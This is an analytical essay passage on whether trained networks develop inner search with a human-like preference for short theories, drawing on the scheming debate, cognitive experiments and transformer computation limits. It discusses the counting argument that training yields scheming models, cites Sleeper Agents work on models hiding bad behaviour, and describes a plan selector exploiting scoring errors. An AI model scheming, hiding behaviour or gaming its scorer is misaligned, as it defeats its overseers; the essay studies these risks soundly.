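This objection weakens premise 4 of the inference most, that training can favour fast computation. If every setting of the parameters takes equally long to run, training has no faster setting to select. Ordinary training would then lack the selection for speed that supposedly shaped the brain, and developers would have to add it, for instance with the penalties that Colognese suggested.

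The objection is weaker against a simplicity bias. Hubinger replied that he could trivially adapt the mathematics to algorithms of a fixed size and usually did so, and Belrose asked him for an example. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction* contains one. In this discussion, Lucius, a researcher identified by first name, supposes that all programs have the same length and the same probability. Simple hypotheses are still more probable, because more programs implement them. If programs are 100 bits long and one hypothesis needs only the first 20 bits, with the machine ignoring the rest, then 2^80 programs implement it. Only 2^50 programs implement a rival hypothesis that needs 50 bits. The simpler hypothesis is therefore 2^30 times as probable, the same ratio that Solomonoff's formula gives. The ignored bits correspond to the freedom to change some of a network's parameters without changing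 what the network does.

Vendrov had already given a counterexample to this kind of reasoning, in reply to a comment on his essay. Suppose the whole model is a single square matrix, a table of numbers that multiplies the input. Some matrices discard part of the input, and each of these simpler behaviours takes up more of the parameter space than any one behaviour that keeps all the information. But a matrix chosen at random almost certainly keeps everything, and what it does generally has no shorter description than the matrix itself, so the pressure towards short descriptions is "infinitesimal". The example shows that having parameters of fixed size is not enough to create a simplicity bias. Large networks could still have one, since they differ from this model in having many layers and much redundancy.

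Many researchers still find it useful to think of networks as containing programs. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (Furman, 2026) argues that training does something like constructing programs. It describes this idea as widespread among researchers at leading laboratories, but also as a hypothesis that needs formal work. Constructing a program in small steps can miss a good program if no path of improvements leads to it. This differs from Solomonoff's picture, in which every program competes at once.

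Kaarel and Dmitry, the other participants in Lucius's discussion, used parity to argue this point. The task is to say whether an odd number of the inputs in some hidden subset are 1s. With 100 inputs, a person who thinks of treating each example as an equation can usually find the subset from a little over 100 examples by routine algebra. Making small adjustments to a guessed subset doesn't help, because any wrong subset gives the right answer on exactly half of all possible examples, even if it differs from the right one by a single member. Dmitry said that gradient descent provably cannot learn the most efficient solution, though a network with richer training might solve the problem in another way.

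Parity has a very short description and takes little computation, so neither a simplicity bias nor a speed bias explains why gradient descent struggles to learn it. Belrose prefers to measure simplicity using networks themselves. Randomly initialising a network's parameters gives a probability distribution over functions. Under weak assumptions, this distribution favours low-frequency functions, whose outputs change slowly as their inputs change. Parity is at the opposite extreme, since changing any relevant input reverses the answer. She thinks this bias makes scheming less likely but left the argument for a later essay.

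The parity example also supports the inference from human science, because the person finds what gradient descent cannot. Kaarel made a similar point about the wheel, a simple idea that people can reach by thinking but that is hard to reach through evolution's small local steps. Evolution still produced people who could invent the wheel, and he thought it plausible that gradient descent, with the right setup, could also produce something that thinks up new concepts. Lucius suspected that human thinking is mostly local search, guided by learned rules about what to try next. On either view, a trained thinker can find things that its training process could not have found directly. The fixed size of the circuit limits how much such a thinker can do in one pass, but it does not determine which answers the thinker will select.

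### What counts as search

Vendrov uses "search" for a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best one, and calls a process more search-like the more candidates it considers. Wentworth answered that by general search he meant a process that takes in a problem from some broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing the options and checking each is one way to do this, but it is wildly inefficient. A better method might reuse the results of earlier searches, or solve an easier version of the problem first, as when a route planner uses straight-line distance to guess which roads are worth exploring. He said that people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

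These methods work on many kinds of problem, so a network that had learned them might search without comparing large numbers of candidates. Vendrov agreed that people evaluate few possibilities directly, perhaps a few dozen where standard search algorithms evaluate millions, but for that reason he called human reasoning "not very search-like". He found it strange to call Gauss-Jordan elimination a search, because it solves linear equations without considering any alternatives. Another commenter objected that Wentworth's definition would include lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems.

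Hubinger also uses the term broadly. On AXRP he extended it to searches through plans, strategies, policies, actions or "whatever". *Clarifying mesa-optimization* warns against expecting a search module clearly distinct from the rest of the network. Some networks may mix search and direct calculation so closely that the label hardly matters. For example, a network might run five steps of gradient descent internally before it answers. Vendrov would not call this very search-like, because most of the work is in setting up the starting point and the error to reduce.

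The definition of search affects what human science can show. Physicists construct most of their theories from earlier theories, mathematical symmetries and analogies, rather than listing theories and testing them one by one. Under Vendrov's definition, a physicist barely searches, so her preference for short theories tells us little about networks that do compare many candidates. But then his argument against inner search doesn't rule out networks that think the way she does. Under Wentworth's definition, she clearly searches, and the work of listing candidates is no longer a reason to think a network couldn't search too. Inner search in the numbered argument includes constructing candidates, so it covers the physicist.

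The limit on how many steps a network can run also doesn't determine what an inner search will select, because it doesn't fix how the search ranks the candidates that fit within it. The limit favours fast candidates mainly when the search has to find a candidate and run it in the same pass. If a pass allows 50 steps, for example, a candidate that takes 40 to run leaves only 10 for finding it. This pressure is much weaker when the search chooses a plan for the model to carry out over many later passes.

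Vendrov suggests that a model that writes code for another computer to run would share human programmers' bias towards explicit search with simple objectives. If the model learns this bias from code people have written, networks could pick up the human preference for short programs through imitation, even if the analogy with evolution fails completely.

The result of a search also depends on which candidates it considers. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes plans for an operation and another network picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The choice depends on what the language model tends to propose as well as on the scoring. If the language model proposes a very large number of plans, they expect the system to pick one that exploits errors in the scoring, such as having staff clean the room constantly and never operate.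 They do not expect elaborate plots to prevent lawsuits. Similarly, a network whose fast heuristics supply the candidates might return fast answers even if its scoring favours short ones. A physicist's preference for simplicity might likewise come partly from which theories occur to her.

### Experiments in place of analogy

Humans differ from neural networks in many ways at once, and nobody can rerun human evolution without schools, or with more plentiful energy, to see which of these differences produced the preference for short theories. Researchers can train a small network a thousand times and change one condition at a time, so a series of experiments might show which differences matter, which the human example cannot. This argument for experiments doesn't depend on what search is or how many resources it uses.

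Belrose and Pope give an example of plausible reasoning that experiments contradicted. According to the counting argument for scheming, far more possible goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well for its own sake, so training will probably produce a schemer. They construct a parallel argument that networks should memorise their training data and fail on anything new. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, which have 19,999 possible answers. Among all the functions that fit the examples, the share that gets even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Someone counting functions would therefore expect the network to fail, but real networks do learn to add numbers they have not seen. Wider networks can represent more of the bad functions, but they usually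 generalise better than narrow ones.

Networks can learn the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set. These networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. In one comparison, ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new data, although networks with accuracy below 53 per cent lay close by in parameter space.

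Hubinger replied that the parallel argument counts the wrong things. A simple rule has an enormous number of implementations, so counting programs instead of functions favours the simple rule. This is a reasonable correction, but people making it already knew what result the count had to produce. He was also willing to count over the parameters of real networks, but thought nobody understood that space well enough. He had become more optimistic about experiments than about theory for settling how likely scheming is, and cited his work on *Sleeper Agents*, in which researchers trained models to hide bad behaviour and then tested whether safety training removed it.

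*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a similar complaint about comparisons with evolution. It replies to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that AI systems trained by current methods will acquire alien preferences and eventually kill everyone. The reply calls their case more of an extended metaphor than an argument, and objects that they offer no theory that data could refute. The inference from human science does make a testable prediction, at least in its tendency version. Networks penalized for computation should often contain searches that return short, slow answers when longer, faster ones are available. But once someone runs that test, its result should count for much more than the example of physicists.

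Direct study of networks may produce results that fit together. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging.

Applying experimental results to future systems also requires an analogy. A finding about a small network that solves mazes may not hold for a large model that works on a problem for hours. Human science at least involves a highly capable searcher, and it can suggest what to test. If the example is sound, it proves the possibility claim, and finding an inherited speed bias in any number of small networks could not refute that claim.

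### Three disputes of fact

Much of the disagreement comes from differing beliefs about why humans prefer short theories. Besides ease of search and the need to teach theories, Vendrov's account cites the high price of a programmer's time, a cause that an ordinary network does not share. Some of the same people also disagree about what makes humans capable. One commenter told Vendrov that search must be central, since people could build steam engines without first breeding better engineers over generations. Vendrov gave more of the credit to culture.

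The two sides also disagree about how tight the budgets are. Vendrov's 50 steps leave very little room for search, while Carlsmith's figure leaves a good deal more. A chain of thought also lets a model continue a search from one pass to the next.

Evolution and gradient descent also differ in how selection affects thinking. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares evolution to a developer who puts billions of times more optimisation into the learning within each brain than into the outer process, then deletes each brain soon after, whereas gradient descent keeps what is learned. Its closer control might narrow the gap between what selection favours and what a searcher prefers. But if scientists favour slow theories because a hurried search finds short answers first, closer control that rewards quick thinking could widen the gap.

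## Whether the preference for simple theories comes from single minds or from culture

Scientists may prefer short theories only because they have to teach them, in which case human science is weak evidence of what brains favour by themselves. Nobody can study a physicist who grew up without a culture, but psychologists can give people small, unfamiliar problems, one person at a time, and see whether they pick the simpler answer. They can also do this with children too young for school.

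### One disease or two

Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to explain an imaginary alien's two symptoms, sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always causes both symptoms, a second causes only the soreness, a third causes only the spots, and nothing else causes either. The students chose the most satisfying explanation from a list of single diseases and pairs of diseases. When they knew nothing about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease that causes both symptoms.

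That result could reflect sound reasoning, because if all three diseases are equally rare, an alien is more likely to have one of them than two. Lombrozo therefore told 144 other students how many aliens had each disease, and varied the numbers so that the pair ranged from much less likely than the single disease to ten times more likely. In a further experiment, 108 students learned the frequencies by viewing screens of aliens who had tested positive or negative.

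| Odds of the single disease against the pair | Chose the single disease (written frequencies) | Chose the single disease (frequencies seen on screen) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94% | 96% |
| 9 to 10 | 89% | 59% |
| 1 to 2 | 67% | 56% |
| 1 to 10 | 39% | 41% |

The students did respond to the frequencies, but they started with a lean towards the single disease. Lombrozo estimated its size from the written version. As a group, the students behaved like someone who weighs the frequencies correctly after first favouring the single disease by about 4 to 1. When the pair was twice as likely, for example, this gives

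4/1 × 1/2 = 2/1

in favour of the single disease, so about two thirds of students should choose it, and 67 per cent did. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.3 to 6.

The choice also affected what people believed they had seen. In the on-screen version with odds of 1 to 2, about 7 per cent of the aliens had the disease that explains both symptoms. Students who chose the pair of diseases estimated 8 per cent on average, while those who chose the single disease estimated 19 per cent.

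The students' preference for the simpler explanation nearly vanished when Lombrozo told them how many aliens had both of the other diseases. In her last experiment, 50 aliens had the single disease and about 73 had both of the others. Only 17 per cent of students chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent of an earlier group that saw the same frequencies without the joint figure. Most students could have worked out that figure themselves, since 69 per cent of those in the earlier experiment correctly solved a separate problem of the same kind. Those who solved it were not reliably more likely to choose the pair. The students seem to have relied on simplicity instead of doing a calculation they knew how to do.

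### Children before school

Lombrozo's participants were students at an elite university, and some had probably heard of Occam's razor. Bonawitz and Lombrozo, in *Occam's Rattle*, gave a similar problem to children between about four and six years old, using a toy with a light and a fan. A red chip turned on the light when dropped into the toy, a green chip turned on the fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The experimenter counted chips into a container, poured them into a bag, and then pretended to knock the bag over by accident, and the light and the fan both came on. She said that one or two chips might have fallen into the toy and asked the child which colors they were.

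A blue chip is the one-cause answer, and a red chip and a green chip together are the two-cause answer. The experimenters made the two-cause answer up to six times as likely as the one-cause answer by adding more red and green chips to the bag. Each group had 16 children or 16 adults.

| Odds of one cause against two | Children: one cause / two causes / other | Adults: one cause / two causes |
|---|---|---|
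| 1 to 1 | 8 / 1 / 7 | 6 / 10 |
| 1 to 2 | 10 / 3 / 3 | 2 / 14 |
| 1 to 4 | 6 / 9 / 1 | 3 / 13 |
| 1 to 6 | 5 / 10 / 1 | 1 / 15 |

At even odds, the children chose one cause over two by 8 to 1. A second experiment used chips whose colours did not match the parts of the toy, and a mechanical claw that the experimenter said was equally likely to pick up one chip or two. Of 20 children, 10 gave the one-cause answer at even odds and 5 gave the two-cause answer. At odds of 1 to 6, the numbers were 6 and 13. The effect was fragile, however. When the same children went on to the other set of odds, more than half repeated their first answer.

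The adults in this task showed no preference for simple explanations, and probability alone accounts for their answers. If schooling produced the preference, they should have shown it more strongly than the children did. Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that people rely on simplicity when they have nothing better to go on, and that the adults could judge the odds well enough not to need it. The result counts against school as the source, but it doesn't rule out culture, since a four-year-old has already spent years listening to adults explain things.

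The preference also depends on the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* describes an experiment with 544 adults. They strongly preferred the simple explanation when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as in the alien problem. The preference was modest when they chose between one cause and two jointly sufficient causes of a single effect. Under a third arrangement, they preferred the complex explanation.

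### Ignoring what is absent

In a later set of studies, *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo looked at how people reach the simple answer. They suspected that people think about the causes an explanation includes and forget those it leaves out. One of their examples is an antique clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, while worn gears would cause the first and a winding malfunction would cause the second.

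Suppose that each fault is present in 20 per cent of clocks, independently of the others. Someone who ignores absent faults compares the chance of misplaced spring-plugs, 20 per cent, with the chance of both other faults, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. Someone who takes the explanations to mean "this fault and no other" has to multiply in the absences:

spring-plugs only: 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8 per cent

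gears and winding only: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2 per cent

Both methods favour the single fault. If each fault is instead present in 80 per cent of clocks, the person who ignores absences compares 80 per cent with 64 per cent and still favours the single fault. But a clock with only one fault is now unusual, and the full calculation gives 3.2 per cent for the single fault and 12.8 per cent for the pair, which favours the pair by 4 to 1.

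Vrantsidis and Lombrozo put problems like this to 291 adults and stated which faults were absent, as in "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)". The adults answered on a scale from 5 for the single fault to −5 for the pair. Asked what had caused a clock's problems, they averaged 1.84 when the faults were rare. With common faults, the full calculation would have produced an equally strong preference for the pair, but the average was still 1.13 in favour of the single fault. Of the 96 people in this part of the study whose answers the researchers could classify, about 43 per cent favoured the single fault throughout and 14 per cent switched as the full calculation requires.

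A persistent belief that faults are rare, among other things, could produce the same pattern. So Vrantsidis and Lombrozo changed the problem to make absent causes matter. In one version, a factory used exactly four ounces of oil in a day. Machine A takes four ounces, and machines B and C take two each. Refilling all three would have used eight, so anyone explaining the four ounces has to consider which machines were not refilled. The unjustified preference for the single cause shrank in such problems. It also shrank when the researchers described an absence as a cause with its own effect.

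A person who ignores absent causes has less to keep in mind. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo did not measure mental effort, but if this shortcut reduces it, at least part of the human preference for simple explanations is a by-product of saving mental effort.

### Short and cheap at the same time

This makes it harder to use these experiments to support the inference to neural networks. In the alien, toy and clock problems, the answer with fewer causes is shorter to state and probably also easier to check and remember, so a searcher that cared only about saving effort could make the same choices. The experiments may therefore have found a speed bias that looks like a simplicity bias. They don't show people choosing a shorter answer when another answer takes less effort.

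An earlier pair of studies partly supports this reading. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) asked 233 adults to rate, from 0 to 100, either how probable or how satisfying they found explanations of an alien's symptoms. The adults also estimated how common the diseases were and how reliably they caused the symptoms. After the researchers allowed for these estimates, single diseases still scored about 28 points higher on both ratings. A second group of 233 was given the numbers instead of having to estimate them. The advantage of single diseases in their probability ratings fell to about 13 points, so people relied less on simplicity when they had less to work out.

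For satisfaction, the advantage stayed near 24 points, and the drop from the first study was too small to be reliable. People therefore seem to like simple explanations for some reason other than the difficulty of estimating probabilities. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo mention that such explanations may be easier to process, or may be compressed in a way that helps memory and communication. Easier processing would again mean less mental effort. Easier communication would connect the preference to culture, even when a person judges the explanations alone.

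Bonawitz and Lombrozo doubt that mental limits explain their results, because children readily gave the two-cause answer when the chips strongly favoured it. This is a good argument against a cap on how many causes a child can consider, but a weaker one against the possibility that considering a second cause takes a little extra effort. In that case, a child would avoid the second cause when the evidence is even and accept it when the evidence is strong, which is how the children behaved.

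Experiments in which people write programs better distinguish a preference for short programs from a preference for programs that take few actions to run. *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* (Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues, 2018) compared the two. For example, a robot might have to reach a lamp. One program defines a routine of four moves and calls it three times, which takes seven instructions and 12 actions. A more direct route takes only nine actions, but they follow no pattern, so the program needs nine instructions. People in the study gave more weight to keeping the program short than to keeping the number of actions low.

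In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation* (Correa, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023), participants also wrote programs that produce sequences of actions. Both program length and the number of actions influenced what participants wrote, and they reused routines more than program length alone would predict.

This is the best evidence here that individuals with nobody to teach sometimes choose a short description over a quick procedure. But the person only writes the description, and the robot performs the extra actions. That resembles Vendrov's account of programmers, who save their own time by making the machine do more work. A repeated routine may also be easier to picture than nine unrelated moves. The result would apply more readily to a network if people had to carry out every step in their heads.

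### Small changes to an existing theory

Someone explaining a clock's faults chooses among known causes, but a physicist may have to invent a new kind of cause or a new law. Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, argue that people invent such ideas by making small, partly random changes to their existing ones and keeping the changes that work. They compare the process to natural selection, which also produces complicated things without foresight.

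Bramley and colleagues take their candidate mechanisms from software that writes programs. One such method removes a branch of the current hypothesis, generates a random replacement, and keeps the new version if it does well enough. Another stores useful fragments so that later hypotheses can include each in one step. They think such mechanisms could explain several known habits of thought, including anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting point.

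Random growth favours short additions even if nobody prefers them. If each part of a replacement branch is chosen from four equally likely options, a particular five-part branch turns up on average once in 4^5 = 1,024 attempts, and a particular ten-part branch about once in a million. These odds don't depend on how long the branch takes to use, so a mind that searched this way would find short, slow additions sooner than long, fast ones.

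However, a short change can make a theory longer. An astronomer whose model is slightly wrong can add one more small circle to a planet's path. This takes less work than starting again, but a hundred such repairs produce a very complicated theory. Local search in one mind therefore better explains why people make modest repairs than why scientists admire short theories. It also leaves a large role for other people, since most of the ideas a scientist modifies came from someone else.

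### What teaching does to a theory

In *Downloading Culture.zip*, Kleiman-Weiner, Sosa and colleagues treat learning from others as program induction, in which a learner works out a program that would produce what others do. They point out that a culture can build on earlier achievements only if each generation learns faithfully enough from the last. But teaching takes time, and no teacher can demonstrate everything. This limit, called the transmission bottleneck, can make a body of knowledge simpler even if nobody is trying to simplify it.

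Simon Kirby and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 with invented languages. The first learner studied made-up names for pictures of moving shapes. The 27 pictures covered every combination of three shapes, three colours and three kinds of motion. Each learner saw the names of about half the pictures and then had to name them all, and those answers became the next learner's lessons. After ten learners the languages were much easier to learn. In some chains this was because a few words had come to cover many pictures. When the experimenters removed duplicate names from the lessons, the languages developed regular parts for colour, shape and motion.

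A calculation shows how strong the pressure is. Suppose that each learner sees 14 of the 27 names, remembers them perfectly and makes up the rest. If the names have no pattern, each one has a 14 in 27 chance of reaching the next learner. Its chance of surviving ten learners is

(14/27)^10 ≈ 0.0014

so on average fewer than one of the original 27 names survives. Now suppose that every name combines a part for the shape, a part for the colour and a part for the motion. There are only nine parts to learn, and each appears in nine names. The chance that a learner's 14 names all lack a particular part is about 0.00015. Over ten learners, the chance that any part is ever lost is below 1.5 per cent. A patterned language therefore lasts once it appears, and a patternless one keeps changing until some pattern takes hold.

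None of these learners needs to value simplicity, though they must be able to notice a pattern and extend it to new pictures. A slight tendency to simplify in each learner can have a large effect over many generations. If 5 per cent of the people who hold a long version of a theory switch to a shorter one in each generation, and nobody switches back, fewer than 8 per cent still hold the long version after 50 generations. An observer would then see a community that overwhelmingly uses the short theory, even though only a small share of those who had learned the long version switched in any one generation.

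The bottleneck favours whatever takes little time to teach, regardless of how long it takes to use. A law that fits on one page can be passed on whether applying it takes a minute or a year. Culture is therefore a good explanation of the preference that the argument from human science needs, which is for theories that are short but slow to use. The experiments on single minds mostly involve answers that are both short and quick to use.

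Another experiment shows that a tradition's products may reveal little about the minds that made them. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) asked people to adjust the weights on a wheel so that it would roll down a track as fast as possible. Each person in a chain could see the last few attempts of the person before. The wheels became faster along the chain, but people's understanding of why some wheels were faster did not improve. The experiment measured speed, not simplicity, so it supports only the general point that a chain of people can arrive at something none of them was looking for or understood.

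### Planetary laws and planetary tables

Astronomers have produced both compact laws and quick methods of calculation, and often the same people produced both. In the second century, Ptolemy described the paths of the planets with circles that moved on other circles. He also produced tables for people who needed positions without working through the geometry.

In 1609, Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, each with the Sun at one focus, and stated that a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. He had tried an egg-shaped path first, which fits the idea that people search by modifying what they already have.

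Kepler's account is short but awkward to use. To find a planet's position on a given date, an astronomer has to solve

M = E − e × sin E

where M is an angle that grows steadily with time, e measures how stretched the ellipse is, and E is the angle that fixes the planet's place on it. No formula made from a finite number of ordinary operations gives E directly. The astronomer has to guess a value, put it into the equation and correct it. For Mars, e is about 0.093. When M is 90 degrees, a first guess of 90 degrees leads to 95.33 degrees and then to 95.31, where it settles. Further work turns this angle into a direction in the sky as seen from a moving Earth. Kepler's *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627 did much of the calculation in advance.

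Isaac Newton's law of gravitation, published in 1687, widened the gap between how easy a theory is to state and how easy it is to use. Under this law, any two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Kepler's ellipses follow from the law when there are only two bodies. With three or more, no practical general formula gives their positions, so astronomers calculate the motion in small steps or add up long series of corrections.

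Navigators could not do this at sea. People on land did the calculations beforehand, and from 1767 the British *Nautical Almanac* listed the Moon's distance from the Sun and certain stars at three-hour intervals. A navigator could compare the list with his own observations to find his longitude. Similarly, modern astronomers carefully compute the motions of the planets, then publish simple polynomials that reproduce the results over short periods.

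Astronomers kept Newton's law as their account of how planets move and used the tables to find out where a planet would be that night. Endress's point that scientists sometimes prefer whatever is easier to calculate with holds for the second use. Accuracy mattered for both. Kepler's system gained credibility when Pierre Gassendi saw Mercury cross the face of the Sun in 1631, as Kepler had predicted. Premise 2, that scientists often choose a short theory over a quicker rival, therefore holds mainly when they want a general account that will cover new cases, and much less when they need one answer soon.

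A search inside a network could face a job like the navigator's, if the network has to produce the next word, or like Newton's, if it has to find a rule for an unfamiliar problem. Culture also made it easier for astronomers to keep a theory that was slow to calculate with, because a few people did the calculations and thousands used the results. A person who had to work out every position alone, from memory and in a hurry, would have had good reason to replace Newton's law with rules of thumb. So without culture, the gap between simple theories and thinking that takes little effort would probably have been smaller, though the program-writing experiments suggest it would not have disappeared.

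### Whether networks lack a culture

A language model learns from the written record of human science, which has already passed through the transmission bottleneck many times. Far more documents state Newton's law than reproduce any one page of an eighteenth-century almanac, and many of them call the law fundamental and the almanac's tables a convenience. A model that learns to continue such documents will learn to write the same way.

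A network could therefore pick up the human preference through imitation, as in Vendrov's example of a model that writes code. But what a model writes about theories is weak evidence of how its inner search ranks candidates. A network could write an essay praising Newton's law and still predict a planet's position by adjusting positions it had memorised. Imitation also gives little reason to expect simplicity in areas people have written little about, such as how a model chooses among its own internal plans.

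Nothing inside a single forward pass resembles teaching, because each layer's results go to the next as long lists of numbers and don't have to be put into words. Training has no such bottleneck either, because gradient descent carries all the parameters over from one step to the next. A search within one forward pass therefore lacks this reason to favour short theories.

Networks do form chains of learners, because developers often train a new model partly on text that an older one wrote. The new model sees only a sample of what the older one could have produced, so the calculation about the 27 names roughly applies. The new model is likely to learn a regular habit that appears in many of the examples and miss an isolated exception.

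Some systems also divide a research problem among several copies of a model, which keep notes in shared files and read one another's reports. Suppose ten copies each produce 50,000 words of working, and a coordinating copy can read 20,000. Each can then pass on 2,000 words, or 4 per cent of its work. A one-sentence finding will fit easily, but a long list of special cases may not. The coordinator could end up with short theories for the same reason that a scientific community does, even if the searches inside the individual copies had no preference for them.

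Shared files can weaken this effect. A copy that has written a long but fast program can save it and mention it in one line, and another copy can run it without understanding it, much as a navigator used the almanac. What such a system keeps will then depend partly on whether later copies have to understand a result, which favours short statements, or only run it. When they only run it, length matters much less, and a penalty on computing time could favour the fast program.

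## How much computation a forward pass allows, and how much a scientist has

Comparing a scientist's computation with that of one forward pass means comparing years of work with a fraction of a second. An astronomer can't apply Newton's law to the planets in a fraction of a second either.

### Serial steps in brains and networks

In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Jerome Feldman argued that brains must compute largely in parallel. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people can recognise a familiar face in about half a second, so recognition can take only about 100 steps in sequence, however many neurons work side by side at each step. This 100-step rule also suggests that a forward pass resembles a single act of recognition, because a large language model with 100 layers takes about 100 steps from input to output.

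A language model makes a new forward pass for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. The totals below use illustrative figures of 200 steps a second (a hundred steps in half a second) and about 2,000 hours in a working year.

| Activity | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|
| Recognising a face (half a second) | about 100 |
| One forward pass through 100 layers | about 100 |
| Writing 100,000 tokens with the same network | 10 million |
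| A physicist's working year | about 1.4 billion |

The physicist's year has about 14 million times as many steps as one pass, but only about 144 times as many as the long chain of thought. Carlsmith's example allowed for up to ten steps per layer, which would cut the second figure to about 14. However, a chain of thought carries less information between steps than a brain, whose whole state persists from one moment to the next. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits. Later passes can also use the intermediate results of earlier ones, but the top layer's results reach the bottom layer only through the token.

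If a theory takes a million steps to apply, a network can't apply it in one forward pass, and a scientist can't apply it at a glance. Whether the network can apply it at all depends on how many passes it can make and how well it uses them.

### What one pass can compute

Most language models are transformers, networks in which each layer can combine information from every earlier position in the text. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on an earlier result that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if they answer straight after reading the input. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer, though the number of gates may grow. A gate can take any number of inputs, and some gates check whether more than half of their inputs are 1, which lets the circuit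 count.

TC⁰ circuits can multiply long numbers, sort long lists and compute parity. Gradient descent's trouble with parity therefore comes from how training works, not from a shortage of layers. But if widely believed conjectures in complexity theory hold, these circuits cannot determine in general whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links. They also cannot simulate every finite-state machine, a simple device that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each.

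These results concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't determine how much a particular network can compute. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ceiling of a Task*, using a puzzle equivalent to rotating an object with 60 possible orientations. The network reads a list of rotations and has to name the final orientation, which a random guess gets right one time in 60. The researchers trained small transformers to answer without written working, and gave them the correct orientation after every rotation during training. Networks with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

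An eight-layer network can track a sequence of 110 rotations, probably because the rotations can be grouped. A network can combine neighbouring pairs into single rotations, then combine the results in pairs, and seven such rounds are enough for 128 rotations. If a calculation allowed no grouping, the same network could carry out far fewer steps. The limit therefore depends on both the number of layers and how much of the work can be done in parallel.

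Large models did much worse on the same puzzle. He and colleagues described it in words, including the effect of each rotation, to openly available Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to answer at once, none got more than 3 per cent right, even with only four rotations, whereas the eight-layer networks had followed more than a hundred. Depth cannot explain this, since the large models have many more layers. They had not trained on this puzzle, and apparently had no method for it that would run in one pass. A search working on an unfamiliar problem in one pass may therefore be much more limited than the number of layers implies.

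An inner search can therefore compare a great many candidates in parallel in one forward pass, if each takes only a few steps to evaluate.

### What written working adds

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how far a chain of thought raises the limit. If the input has n tokens and the model writes t more before answering, a transformer can imitate any t steps of a simple computer called a Turing machine. A Turing machine can in turn do whatever the transformer does in roughly

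t² + n² steps,

leaving aside factors that grow slowly. A chain that grows only as the logarithm of the input, such as 10 tokens for an input of 1,000, adds little. A chain as long as the input lets the network imitate any finite-state machine. If the chain may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the network can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time of that kind.

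The proof that t tokens suffice uses a slightly modified transformer and shows only that suitable parameters exist, which training may not find. In the rotation puzzle, networks that wrote down the orientation after every rotation solved all lists of up to 128 rotations. Networks that He and colleagues trained to write it down less often, and so to combine several rotations per token, stayed at chance. A four-layer network has enough depth to combine a few rotations at once, so training was probably the cause of the failure.

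By this measure each token produced one useful step rather than a hundred, so a chain of 100,000 tokens would give 100,000 useful steps instead of 10 million. But the same correction applies to people, since doing one sum in the head takes at least as long as recognising a face. If each useful step takes a person half a second, the working year has about 14 million of them, and the ratio is again 144.

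He and colleagues also tested whether the models need the written text to reach the right answer. When they replaced the small networks' completed chains with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell from 100 per cent to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent, which is chance. In open reasoning models, replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 82 points for the largest model on a harder set from 2024. The models still got between 13 and 33 per cent of the MATH-500 answers right, and the largest model got the most. These models had been trained to write before answering, so some of the loss may come from making them work in an unfamiliar way.

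A network can reason without writing text. Some researchers feed a network's internal values back into it in place of a token, or run a block of layers several times before it answers. This adds sequential steps, and more than 17 bits can pass from one round to the next. But He and colleagues show that the earlier limits still apply if the number of rounds is fixed in advance. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, allow more parallel computation but add no depth. The same limits apply to Jev, a model announced in September 2026 that gives probabilities for all possible answers after a single pass. Its makers intend it for jobs like sorting and routing requests, which one pass can do.

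A model that writes out its working at length can take many more dependent steps than a single forward pass allows. With 100,000 tokens, it can apply a theory that needs 50,000 dependent steps, though it would have to write them all out. The difference in computation between scientists and networks therefore matters most within a single pass.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Even one forward pass has room for something like a search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the separate search program it normally uses to explore many lines of play. They kept only the network that suggests moves, which has 15 layers and gives every legal move a probability after one pass. This network alone still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

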